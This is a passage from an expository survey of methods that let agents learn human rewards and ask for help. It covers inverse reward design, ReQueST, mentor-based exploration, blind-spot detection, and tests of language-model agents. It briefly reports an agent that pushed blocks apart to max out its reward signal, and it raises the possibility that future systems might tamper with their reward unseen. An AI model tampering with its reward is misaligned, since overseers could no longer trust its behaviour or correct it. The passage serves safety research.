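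Another remedy is to fix some of the rewards in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds on methods that use an "anchor action", whose reward the learner takes as known. A reward oracle could supply that reward. When the view is worth 20, the demonstrations show that the long route is better than the short one by 17, and a query to the oracle can reveal whether the short route is worth −12 or 8. Adding 17 to the answer gives the value of the long route.

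### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Suppose that the patch is harmless and the person, who never makes a mistake, takes the long route for a view worth 4. Because its model of the person is wrong, the robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ is now 92% sure that the patch is harmful. It values an answer at only $3 \times 0.08 = 0.24$, so at a query cost of 1 it will not ask, even though the answer would have corrected its belief.

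Skalse and Abate found that both models with imperfect demonstrators still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly in the same environment, even when they assume the wrong degree of imperfection. Here too, the robot correctly infers that the person prefers the long route. It is wrong only about the paint, but that is the information it needed.

Other mistakes do more damage. The optimal model is not robust to any error in its assumptions about behaviour. All three models can produce large errors in the inferred reward if the learner is even slightly wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, had already concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. People fit these models poorly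 because they tend to avoid risk and, as psychologists have found, don't discount the future at a constant rate.

Learning the behavioural model from data too doesn't guarantee that the learner will infer the right reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner inferring both the reward and the model from the same behaviour will always have degenerate solutions available, even if it prefers simple explanations. The theory doesn't show that a reasonable model will usually fail, and Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a better model of human irrationality reduced the errors.

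Interpreting an oracle's answers also requires a model, as the blind camera example showed. But that model only has to cover mistakes in judging a reward, not how a person plans a route or what they enjoy along the way.

### What an answer adds

A careful person's demonstrations don't show how bad it is to ruin the floor. If the damage from wet paint is $D$, the short route earns $8 - D$, so a person who can see the paint will avoid it whenever $D$ exceeds 3. Even if the robot knew that the person ignored the view, it would learn only that $D$ exceeds 3 from watching them go round wet patches.

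The robot needs a better estimate than that because it can't see which patches are wet, and it should cross a patch only when the risk that it's wet is below $3/D$. An oracle can tell the robot the reward for crossing wet paint without anyone having to cross it.

An oracle's answers also leave gaps. If the robot asks only about patches, it learns nothing about rugs. It may also lack the features to understand what an answer covers. If water and fresh varnish look the same to its sensors, it will cross the varnish after the oracle truthfully says that a puddle of water is harmless. Demonstrations have the advantage that they can draw attention to something the robot might never have asked about, as when a person steps round a loose cable.

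### When the person can teach

Several methods fall between watching and asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning because they thought efficient behaviour makes for poor teaching. For example, someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee should explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot should be able to ask what a button does.

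They model this as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward parameters $\theta$. There is no separate query. Any action by the robot that prompts an informative response can serve as one, and any action by the person can serve as an answer. After the person takes action $a$, the robot updates its beliefs by

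$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta),$$

where $P(a \mid \theta)$ depends on how the person has chosen to teach. This is the rule from ordinary IRL, but the person now knows that the robot is learning.

In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially knows only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, staples are slightly better, so a person thinking only of their own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot takes this as a sign that staples are much better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their output is worth 1, which is 0.02 less. A robot that understands the lesson then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than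 the 90 staples.

The best teaching strategy is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An ordinary expert would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared ordinary and instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task, using 500 random sets of reward parameters. The ordinary demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited other good places as well, which gave the robot lower regret and a more accurate reward function, with either three or ten reward features. The robot did best when it assumed that the demonstrator made some mistakes but was not extremely erratic.

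However, the demonstrators were simulated, and the theory of the best joint strategy assumes that both players can follow a plan agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to compute such strategies without assuming that the person is rational, but finding a strategy that real people would follow is a different problem. In a related method, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot can hand a decision over to the person.

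### Treating a written reward as evidence

People who build robots usually write down a reward function, and they often forget something. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about the true reward, rather than as its definition.

Their assumption is that designers check a reward function by seeing how the robot behaves in training. A written reward is therefore likely if it leads to behaviour there that is good by the true reward. They describe each path by a list of features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and a reward function by a list of weights $w$ on those features. If $\tilde{w}$ is what the designer wrote and $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature list it produces in training, then

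$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is how good the training behaviour would be if $w$ were the true reward, $\beta$ reflects how skilled the designer is, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. One way to approximate this is to work out how the robot would behave in training, treat that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, and apply IRL.

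The robot asks no questions, so it must be cautious wherever the written reward is ambiguous. The researchers had it draw several reward functions from its beliefs and plan for the worst of them. Which one is worst depends on where each function's zero is set. They got the best results by comparing each path with the average features seen in training.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer wrote a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava. Because any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, the robot using inverse reward design did not rely on the written weight, and it went into lava less often.

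In a second version, one sensor read lava as grass and another read it as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors read as a target. The researchers then replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw measurements for each square. The robot still avoided lava fairly well if the designer had written the reward in terms of those measurements, but did worse if a classifier had first sorted the squares into known types of terrain. A classifier that has never seen lava may label it as a target.

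Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of this caution. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would also go round a pot of gold. If the delivery robot's designer had trained it in rooms without patches, the method would send it by the long route in all hundred rooms. It would ruin no floors and score 500, the same as the robot that never asks. To reach 740, it would have to find out which patches are harmless, and the researchers expected the main way to do this would be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

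### Asking the designer to choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions for the designer. In one kind of query, the designer picks from a small set of reward functions the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. In another, the designer sets one or a few reward weights while the others stay fixed.

One example is a program that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay 5 dollars more to avoid a stop and 3 dollars more to avoid an overnight flight. She writes a reward that penalises price and stops, and in training the program picks the 7-dollar non-stop daytime flight she wanted. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, so the program later buys one. To find the missing preference, the program can ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight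 and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Alice likes neither as much as the 7-dollar flight, but by picking the second she reveals that she would pay more than 2 dollars to avoid flying overnight. An ordinary demonstrator would never have shown a choice between two inferior flights.

The agent updates its beliefs after each answer with the same formula as before, except that $Z(w)$ covers only the options in the query. It looks for the query with the greatest expected information gain,

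$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid r^*]\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the agent can't predict. The second rules out questions whose answer would be unpredictable even if the agent knew the true reward, since those would only add noise.

Mindermann and colleagues ran 20 queries in each experiment, mostly with a million candidate reward functions. One task was to choose among 100 flights, and another was to move around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five questions, even small random queries led to lower regret in new environments than repeated inverse reward design, and well-chosen queries lowered regret further. The agent could also infer a complicated true reward from questions about simple rewards.

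The answers came from a simulated designer who made mistakes at exactly the rate the agent assumed, so these results give little evidence of what happens when the agent's model of the designer is wrong. The method also can't learn about a feature that never appears in training. For example, if the training map has no lava, the designer's choices between reward functions can't teach the agent anything about lava.

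Liampas (2023) tried to fix this in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* by having the agent keep querying the designer as it meets new environments. The agent groups these environments into batches and puts the same query to the designer in every environment in a batch. It updates its beliefs after each answer and carries them over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the variance of its reward estimates from their average.

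| Method | Environments per query | Queries | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier active method | 1 | About 50 | About 50 |
| Five queries per batch | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| One query per batch | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Three queries per batch | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The batch versions found the true reward after the number of answers shown, while the earlier method came close but never found it. Comparing only the number of queries, 50 against 1, would exaggerate the improvement because the designer has to answer separately for each environment. Liampas also used a way of choosing queries that takes less computation than the best one in the earlier paper, which may have made the older method look worse.

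When each new batch introduced unfamiliar features, the agent needed about 40 answers. While uncertainty was still high, the cautious planner's rewards varied about half as much as those of a planner that ignored risk, but it also earned less reward. Sometimes it stayed near its starting point because moving anywhere seemed too uncertain. A program with access to the true reward again simulated the designer's answers.

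### How much could the robot be losing?

A robot that learns from demonstrations can also estimate how much worse its policy might be than the best one. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum, gives a high-confidence upper bound on this gap, measured by the demonstrator's true reward, which the robot isn't given. For instance, a 95% bound of 3 means we can be 95% confident that the robot's policy earns at most 3 less reward than the best policy.

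The delivery robot can do a simple version of this calculation with its own candidate rewards. After watching an optimal person, it estimates a 1/3 chance that the paint is wet. Taking the long route loses 3, but only if the patch is harmless, and crossing loses 17, but only if it is wet. The 95% bounds on the loss are therefore 3 for the long route and 17 for crossing, so the robot has a reason to prefer the long route. A tester could let it stop asking once its bound is low enough.

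Such a bound still depends on the behavioural model. The robot that wrongly became 92% sure of wet paint would compute a 90% bound of zero for the long route, although it was losing 3 on every delivery. A tester who knows the true reward can catch this by checking how often the actual loss exceeds the bound, which for 90% bounds should be in no more than about one room in ten.

### Comparing the two fairly

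To compare an agent that asks with one that watches, the tester should give both the same amount of human time. Suppose an answer takes ten seconds and a demonstrated delivery takes a minute. An hour provides 360 answers or 60 demonstrations, so giving one agent as many answers as the other gets demonstrations would favour the one that watches. If every ten seconds of human time subtracts 1 from the score, a demonstration subtracts 6. That is more than even perfect information is worth for one delivery (2.4), but much less than it is worth for 50 deliveries past the same patch (120).

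The figures change if the person would have made the deliveries anyway. Watching them then takes none of their time, so the tester should count only extra time, such as the detours in an instructive demonstration. Questions also differ in how long they take to answer. Saying whether a patch is wet is quick, but choosing among five reward functions means looking at five sets of behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues admitted it was unrealistic to assume people would answer large and small queries equally well, and they wanted to test this with real users.

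Both agents should start with the same candidate rewards and features, and get the same amount of practice. The person who demonstrates should know as much about the patches as the oracle does. If the tester simulates both, either both agents or neither should have a perfect model of the person's mistakes. The tester should count damage during learning whether the robot or the demonstrator causes it, since either can ruin a floor by misjudging a patch.

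The choice of rooms can also decide the result. The agent that asks has an advantage in rooms with a window, while the agent that watches does better in rooms with a loose cable that the asking agent has never considered, so the test needs both kinds of room. The tester could also give a third agent the same hour and let it divide the time between watching and asking. It might watch one delivery to see what the person avoids, then ask why.

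## Can an agent learn what is dangerous without first doing harm?

An oracle that judges only what an agent has already done can prevent repeat accidents but not the first one. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes this as a general limitation of earlier methods for learning from human feedback. In those methods, people rated what the agent had done, so the agent had to reach an unsafe state before anyone could tell it the state was unsafe.

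### Why careful exploration is not enough

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which until it has tried one, and it only gets one try, so no method of exploration can guarantee a good result.

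Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about *asymptotically optimal* agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. This is a weak requirement, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. But they showed that an agent guaranteed to meet it in every environment a computer could simulate will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose all access to situations that could destroy it. They call the latter "incapacitation", because someone who can't get at anything dangerous, even a pen, can't do very much.

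To prove this, suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions exactly $n$ times and then never again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. The guarantee has to cover that environment too, so the agent can never stop trying any sequence. If a sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000. The proof assumes that the agent is not already getting close to the maximum reward forever, since it would then have no reason to keep exploring.

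One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, which meant accepting a tiny chance that he was missing out on flying.

To avoid this outcome, an agent needs to learn about danger from something other than its own trials. It can ask a reward oracle about actions it has only imagined, or, when it is about to act, it can turn to a *mentor*, a source that shows or chooses a safe action.

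### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method around imagined behaviour and called it ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works in four stages:

1. The agent collects records of what happens in the environment, without anyone rating them. From these it learns a generative model, which produces realistic starting states, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they assign a probability $p(\tau)$ to any imagined sequence of behaviour $\tau$.
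2. The agent makes up sequences and shows them to the user, who labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward for a step is the average of these, weighted by how likely each label is.
4. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts to act. It uses the dynamics model to look ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

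Ideally, the agent would ask whichever question has the highest value of information. Reddy and colleagues could not compute this, partly because the agent doesn't know in advance where it will have to act. They used four simpler criteria instead, and the agent makes up one sequence for each:

- *Uncertainty:* the behaviour that the networks disagree about most.
- *High predicted reward:* the behaviour that the networks rate highest, which exposes mistakes the agent would otherwise exploit.
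- *Low predicted reward:* the behaviour that they rate lowest, which adds examples of danger.
- *Novelty:* the behaviour least like anything the user has already labelled.

If $J(\tau)$ is the score for one of these criteria, the agent looks for the sequence that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the imagined behaviour realistic, while a small one lets the agent ask about things that are unlikely or even impossible under its model.

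### Navigation and car racing

In the navigation experiment, an agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it starts at the lower left, so it rarely comes near the trap. In the test, it starts at the upper right and has to get round the trap to reach the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step inside the goal region and −10 for each step inside the trap.

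Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two agents that could ask only about states they had reached. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and they failed in about 75% of test runs. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. However, the agent reached the goal in only about 60–80% of runs, according to learning curves that Leike and Reddy published.

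The early queries show how the high-reward criterion helps. The agent began with a few demonstrations in which the user moved up and to the right to reach the goal. The networks extrapolated that going further in that direction would be even better, so the imagined positions they rated highest were in the upper right corner. The user labelled these positions neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent could act on it.

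However, when the navigation test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did about as well as the agents that queried rewards for real behaviour, or worse.

The car-racing experiment used images from a video game in which a car earns reward for each new patch of road and loses some for driving on the grass. ReQueST's average reward peaked near 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. The researchers also left out each criterion in turn. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most, because the agent rarely sees the car leave the road unless it looks for examples.

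In both experiments, a program with access to the true reward played the user, so the labels were always right.

### The same method with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had contractors do the user's job. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

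Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each while trying to stay safe, which produced about 15,000 recordings for the dynamics model. One contractor then rated 500 imagined clips by drawing a curve that showed how good each moment was. After the agent had learned from these, a contractor rated 200 more clips, chosen for their very high or very low predicted reward. The recordings took 160 hours of human time and the ratings took only 10, so a tester who counted only the ratings would miss most of the help the agent received.

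The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard learning program with access to the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors as they explored. Rahtz and colleagues hadn't tried very hard to prevent these falls, and think more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

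In another version of the task, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal sent to the agent. The standard program pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its signal at the maximum, and it barely learned to eat apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It had learned from people's ratings that touching the blocks was bad before it could touch them, which helps protect against the kind of influence over answers described earlier.

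The agent also had help beyond the ratings. Contractors rated it by its distance from the nearest apple, so the best plan was to walk up to an apple and stay there. To make it eat, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever an apple seemed to have just disappeared. An agent trained with the original method's simple labels, without the curves or the bonus, barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so it had very little to learn from.

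### Dangers the model cannot imagine

An agent can ask only about dangers that its model can produce. In the navigation experiment, Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, so the agent could ask about any position in the square, including those it could not reach from its starting corner. They also tried restricting the questions to what was feasible under the dynamics model, which failed as they expected.

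Another of their experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, is similar. The agent trained on the digits 5 to 9 and was tested on 0 to 4. ReQueST did well, but the researchers had trained its generative model on all ten digits, so it could already draw the unfamiliar ones and ask for their labels. The experiment is a fair test of how well the agent chooses its questions, but it doesn't show that an agent can generate a danger unlike anything in its data.

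An agent may be able to learn what is dangerous without having seen an accident. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment after removing every recording in which a contractor fell or touched a block, and the final agent was about as safe as before. The model could still show the agent close to the edge, and people could rate that as bad. But some accidents don't follow a state that looks dangerous. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it opens its grip. The researchers suggest that practice with plastic cups might help, if the model generalises to porcelain ones.

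Collecting data for the model can also cause the harm that the agent is supposed to avoid. Reddy and colleagues let their agents act at random at this stage, which would be reckless outside a simulation. They argue that the same model can serve many later tasks, so the harm need not be repeated for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace random behaviour. The contractors provided such demonstrations, but this approach requires people who can explore safely, and few people can do that in a task like flying a helicopter.

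Both teams also assumed that a person can recognise danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for current tasks but possibly not for future systems, which might tamper with their reward in ways that nobody can spot.

### Predicting blind spots

Even if the delivery robot could imagine every consequence of crossing wet paint, it couldn't tell which patches in front of it were wet.

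Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents with this kind of gap. For example, a driving agent learns in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, it sees an ambulance as just another vehicle and confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. They call a simulator state a *blind spot* if the agent's action there would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

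The agent uses a limited number of oracle answers to learn where its blind spots are, then asks for help when it thinks it is in one. It can conclude that a state is a blind spot from one report of an unacceptable action, but it can't conclude that a state is safe from ten reports of acceptable actions, because the eleventh vehicle might be an ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore used a statistical method to estimate how noisy the answers were, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in states the agent had not visited. This works only if blind spots are correlated with something the agent can see. An agent with no concept of an ambulance may still notice that a vehicle is unusually large or brightly coloured, just as the delivery robot could learn to ask about shiny patches.

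They tested the method in two simple video games. In one, based on Flappy Bird, the agent has to fly low near copper pipes but can't tell copper from steel. The table shows the agent's results with a lenient oracle, which flags only fairly serious mistakes.

| When the agent asks for help | Average reward | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.66 | 100% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
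| At blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations, with a review of the agent's own choices | −373.46 | 5% |
| Never | −316.17 | 0% |

With corrections, the agent asked only 14% of the time and made up 58% of the difference in performance between never asking and always asking. It still did far worse than an agent that always asked.

The version with a review did worse than never asking, even though it had more accurate information about each state it covered. A competent demonstrator stays well away from danger, so the demonstrations gave little information about the states where the agent would get into trouble. The review approved the agent's choices in the early states, so the agent didn't ask there and flew too high. The version without the review treated every difference from the demonstrator as a warning, so it asked more than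 it needed to, but it did ask in some of the states where it should have.

Corrections are more informative because they come from situations the agent actually reaches. The oracle watches the agent act and stops it just before it makes a mistake. When a mistake would be irreversible, this is safe only if the oracle always reacts in time.

### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid relying on the mentor's reactions by handing over control before it does anything it is unsure about. The mentor then chooses the action, and the agent learns by watching.

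Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor take over. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and to the policies the mentor might be following. Most of the time, it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Occasionally it hands control to the mentor, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to learn a lot. The researchers proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero.

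The mentor does not need to be an expert, or even to know what is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think that in complex environments, a mentor will avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The same mentor might not recognise the danger if an agent started to carry out one of these sequences. If a mentor can recognise every risky action, they agree that it is better to let the agent act and have the mentor block its mistakes.

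Mentee is an idealised agent, because no computer can keep track of every computable environment. Plaut and colleagues point out that the reward guarantees in Cohen and Hutter's line of work measure an agent's performance relative to its earlier errors. By that standard, an agent that has already entered Hell can count as a success.

### Learning from a mediocre adviser

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2017) had proved a guarantee for an agent that can hand any decision to an adviser. The adviser knows the environment and the reward. The agent starts with only a list of hypotheses about them, one of which is true.

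Kosoy's example has three actions. One earns a reward of 1, one earns 0, and one leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The adviser almost never takes the trap, but it only slightly prefers the good action to the useless one, so it earns about half of the possible reward. The agent doesn't know which action is which. It lets the adviser act for a while, notes which action the adviser takes most often, and takes that one from then on. It ends up with nearly all of the possible reward, about twice as much as the adviser.

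If the agent plans for $t$ rounds, the adviser's preference for the good action can be as slight as about $t^{-1/3}$. As in the bandit problems, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations, so detecting this preference takes about $t^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the agent would hand over about 10,000 decisions to the adviser, or 1%, ignoring constant factors.

In general, the agent hands a decision over to the adviser when the expected loss of every available action is too high. One reader of Kosoy's post worked out where the threshold should be. Let $\beta$ measure how reliably the adviser avoids costly mistakes, and suppose the agent acts alone only if its expected loss is below $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$. Over $t$ rounds, it loses up to about $\beta^{-1}t^{1-1/x}$ by acting alone. It hands over about $t^{2/x}$ decisions and loses about $\beta^{-1}$ on each because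 the adviser is imperfect. The two losses grow at the same rate when $x = 3$, where each is about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$.

The agent makes few handovers because it needs help only when its hypotheses imply different best actions. The adviser's choice is then evidence about which hypothesis is true.

For the total loss to approach zero, $\beta$ has to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the adviser must be more careful when there is a longer future to lose. The theorem also allows for an adviser who can become corrupt, for example because someone manipulates them, but only if the adviser, while still uncorrupted, avoids corruption as though it would lead to the worst possible outcome. Kosoy called the assumptions about the adviser "unrealistically strong".

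### Asking when something is unfamiliar

Both Kosoy's agent and Mentee rely on Bayesian inference over a large set of hypotheses, which is usually too hard to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this inference with an assumption about similarity.

In their model, the agent receives an input $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$, which the agent never sees, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

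Learning theory usually aims for regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. That isn't enough here, because small risks add up. An agent with a 0.1% risk in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, while the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$.

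Their main assumption is *local generalization*. If $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do for input $x$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $L$ is some constant. The left side is the change in safety from doing what the mentor would do in situation $x'$ when the agent is actually in situation $x$. The more alike the two situations are, the smaller this change must be. If the mentor crossed a patch that looked very much like this one, crossing this one should be nearly as safe.

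Without the assumption, any departure from what the mentor would do could be fatal, however familiar the situation looks. The agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues proved is impossible in general, even when the mentor's policy is fairly simple. The assumption fails in the delivery robot's rooms. A wet patch and a harmless one look identical to the robot, so the distance between them is zero, and a lesson from one should carry over perfectly to the other. The robot could therefore follow the mentor's example from one room and cross wet paint in the next.

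Local generalization isn't enough either. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another. With $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues used this construction to prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

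The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known set that is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm. The method of Plaut and colleagues combines two rules:

- The agent mostly follows a standard algorithm that favours policies which have agreed with the mentor so far. It also asks at random now and then to keep this record up to date.
- Before acting, it checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks.

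The first rule limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how dangerous each one can be. With both in place, total regret goes to zero.

However, the agent may take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If $n$ features describe a situation, the upper limit on queries over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is 100,000 queries for one feature and about 720,000 for ten. An agent might need far fewer in practice, but a tester who wants to see queries become rare may need a very long test or a very simple environment.

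### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

The 2024 guarantee covers only safety. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that must also earn reward, in Markov decision processes where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the environment. They define regret as the difference between the reward the mentor would collect and the reward the agent collects when both start from the same state. If the agent enters Hell, its regret includes all the reward the mentor would have collected in Heaven. They proved that both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than time.

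The proof builds on the safety result. It splits regret into a part for choosing worse actions and a part for ending up in worse states, then shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model can be used unmodified to keep both parts small. This works because the guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions, and an algorithm can achieve that only by staying close to what the mentor would do. Safe behaviour alone doesn't always earn a high reward, since a robot that stays on its charging dock is safe and earns nothing.

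As a result, the agent can do only as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy's later agent, from 2019, can approach the best possible reward as long as its mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. But that agent can handle only a finite number of states and hypotheses, while Plaut and colleagues' agent can handle infinitely many states. This matters because an agent in the real world will rarely see exactly the same situation twice.

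### What each approach needs, and how to test it

| | Asking about imagined behaviour | Asking a mentor before acting |
|---|---|---|
| What the oracle must know | How good or bad an outcome is, even one that has never happened | A safe action for the present situation |
| When it must be available | Before the agent starts to act | Whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar |
| Where it fails | The model cannot produce the danger | Situations that look alike need different actions |
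| What to measure | Harm and human time while building the model, then harm from new dangers | Harm and queries over time, and whether queries rise when something new appears |

Testing an agent without the oracle is fair if the agent learned from imagined behaviour, because it should have finished asking about rewards before it started to act. The tester can include one danger that appeared in the data used to train the agent's model of the environment and one that did not. If the agent avoids only the first, it probably needs a better model, and more careful questions wouldn't help much.

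The same phase is harder on an agent with a mentor, because even though its queries should become rare, its safety still depends on being able to ask when it meets something unfamiliar. A better test would keep the mentor available and change something late in the test, such as laying a new kind of flooring in room 90. An agent that has stopped asking because it has learned enough should start asking again there. The tester should also run the mentor alone in the same rooms, since these guarantees are mostly relative to what the mentor would have achieved.

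The delivery robot could use both. It could ask about an imagined crossing to learn how much damage wet paint does. Then, before crossing any particular patch, it could ask a mentor who can see the paint.

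## Do language-model agents ask when they should?

A language model, a program trained to produce text, becomes an agent when developers let it use tools such as a booking system or a file store. Users rarely tell an agent everything they want. For example, a user might ask it to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, without saying what to do if no window seat is left. If the agent cancels before checking, the user may end up with no flight.

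For a language-model agent, the user's intention serves as the true reward, and the agent queries it by asking a clarifying question. In a test, the reward oracle may be a simulated user who knows the full intention, a solver that works out which responses are correct, or a programmed check on what the agent did.

The analogy between asking a user and querying a reward oracle is weak in several places. A reward oracle rates how good an outcome is, whereas a user usually supplies a missing fact, such as a colour or a date, and the agent has to work out what follows from it. A user's intention may also not account for harm to other people. Most of these tests don't deduct anything for a question, so the tester has to infer the penalty for asking from extra steps or lost time. And a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people tend to want, so it can often guess an intention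 that a gridworld agent would have to ask about.

### Acting when it should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not carry out a request. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, and the tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the environment or the tools. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of some privacy legislation. The agent should abandon the task in the version where the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

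The pairs, like the delivery robot's two look-alike rooms, distinguish an agent that judges each case from one that follows a habit. An agent that always acts, always asks or always refuses fails one task in every pair. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability $p$ gets both tasks right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

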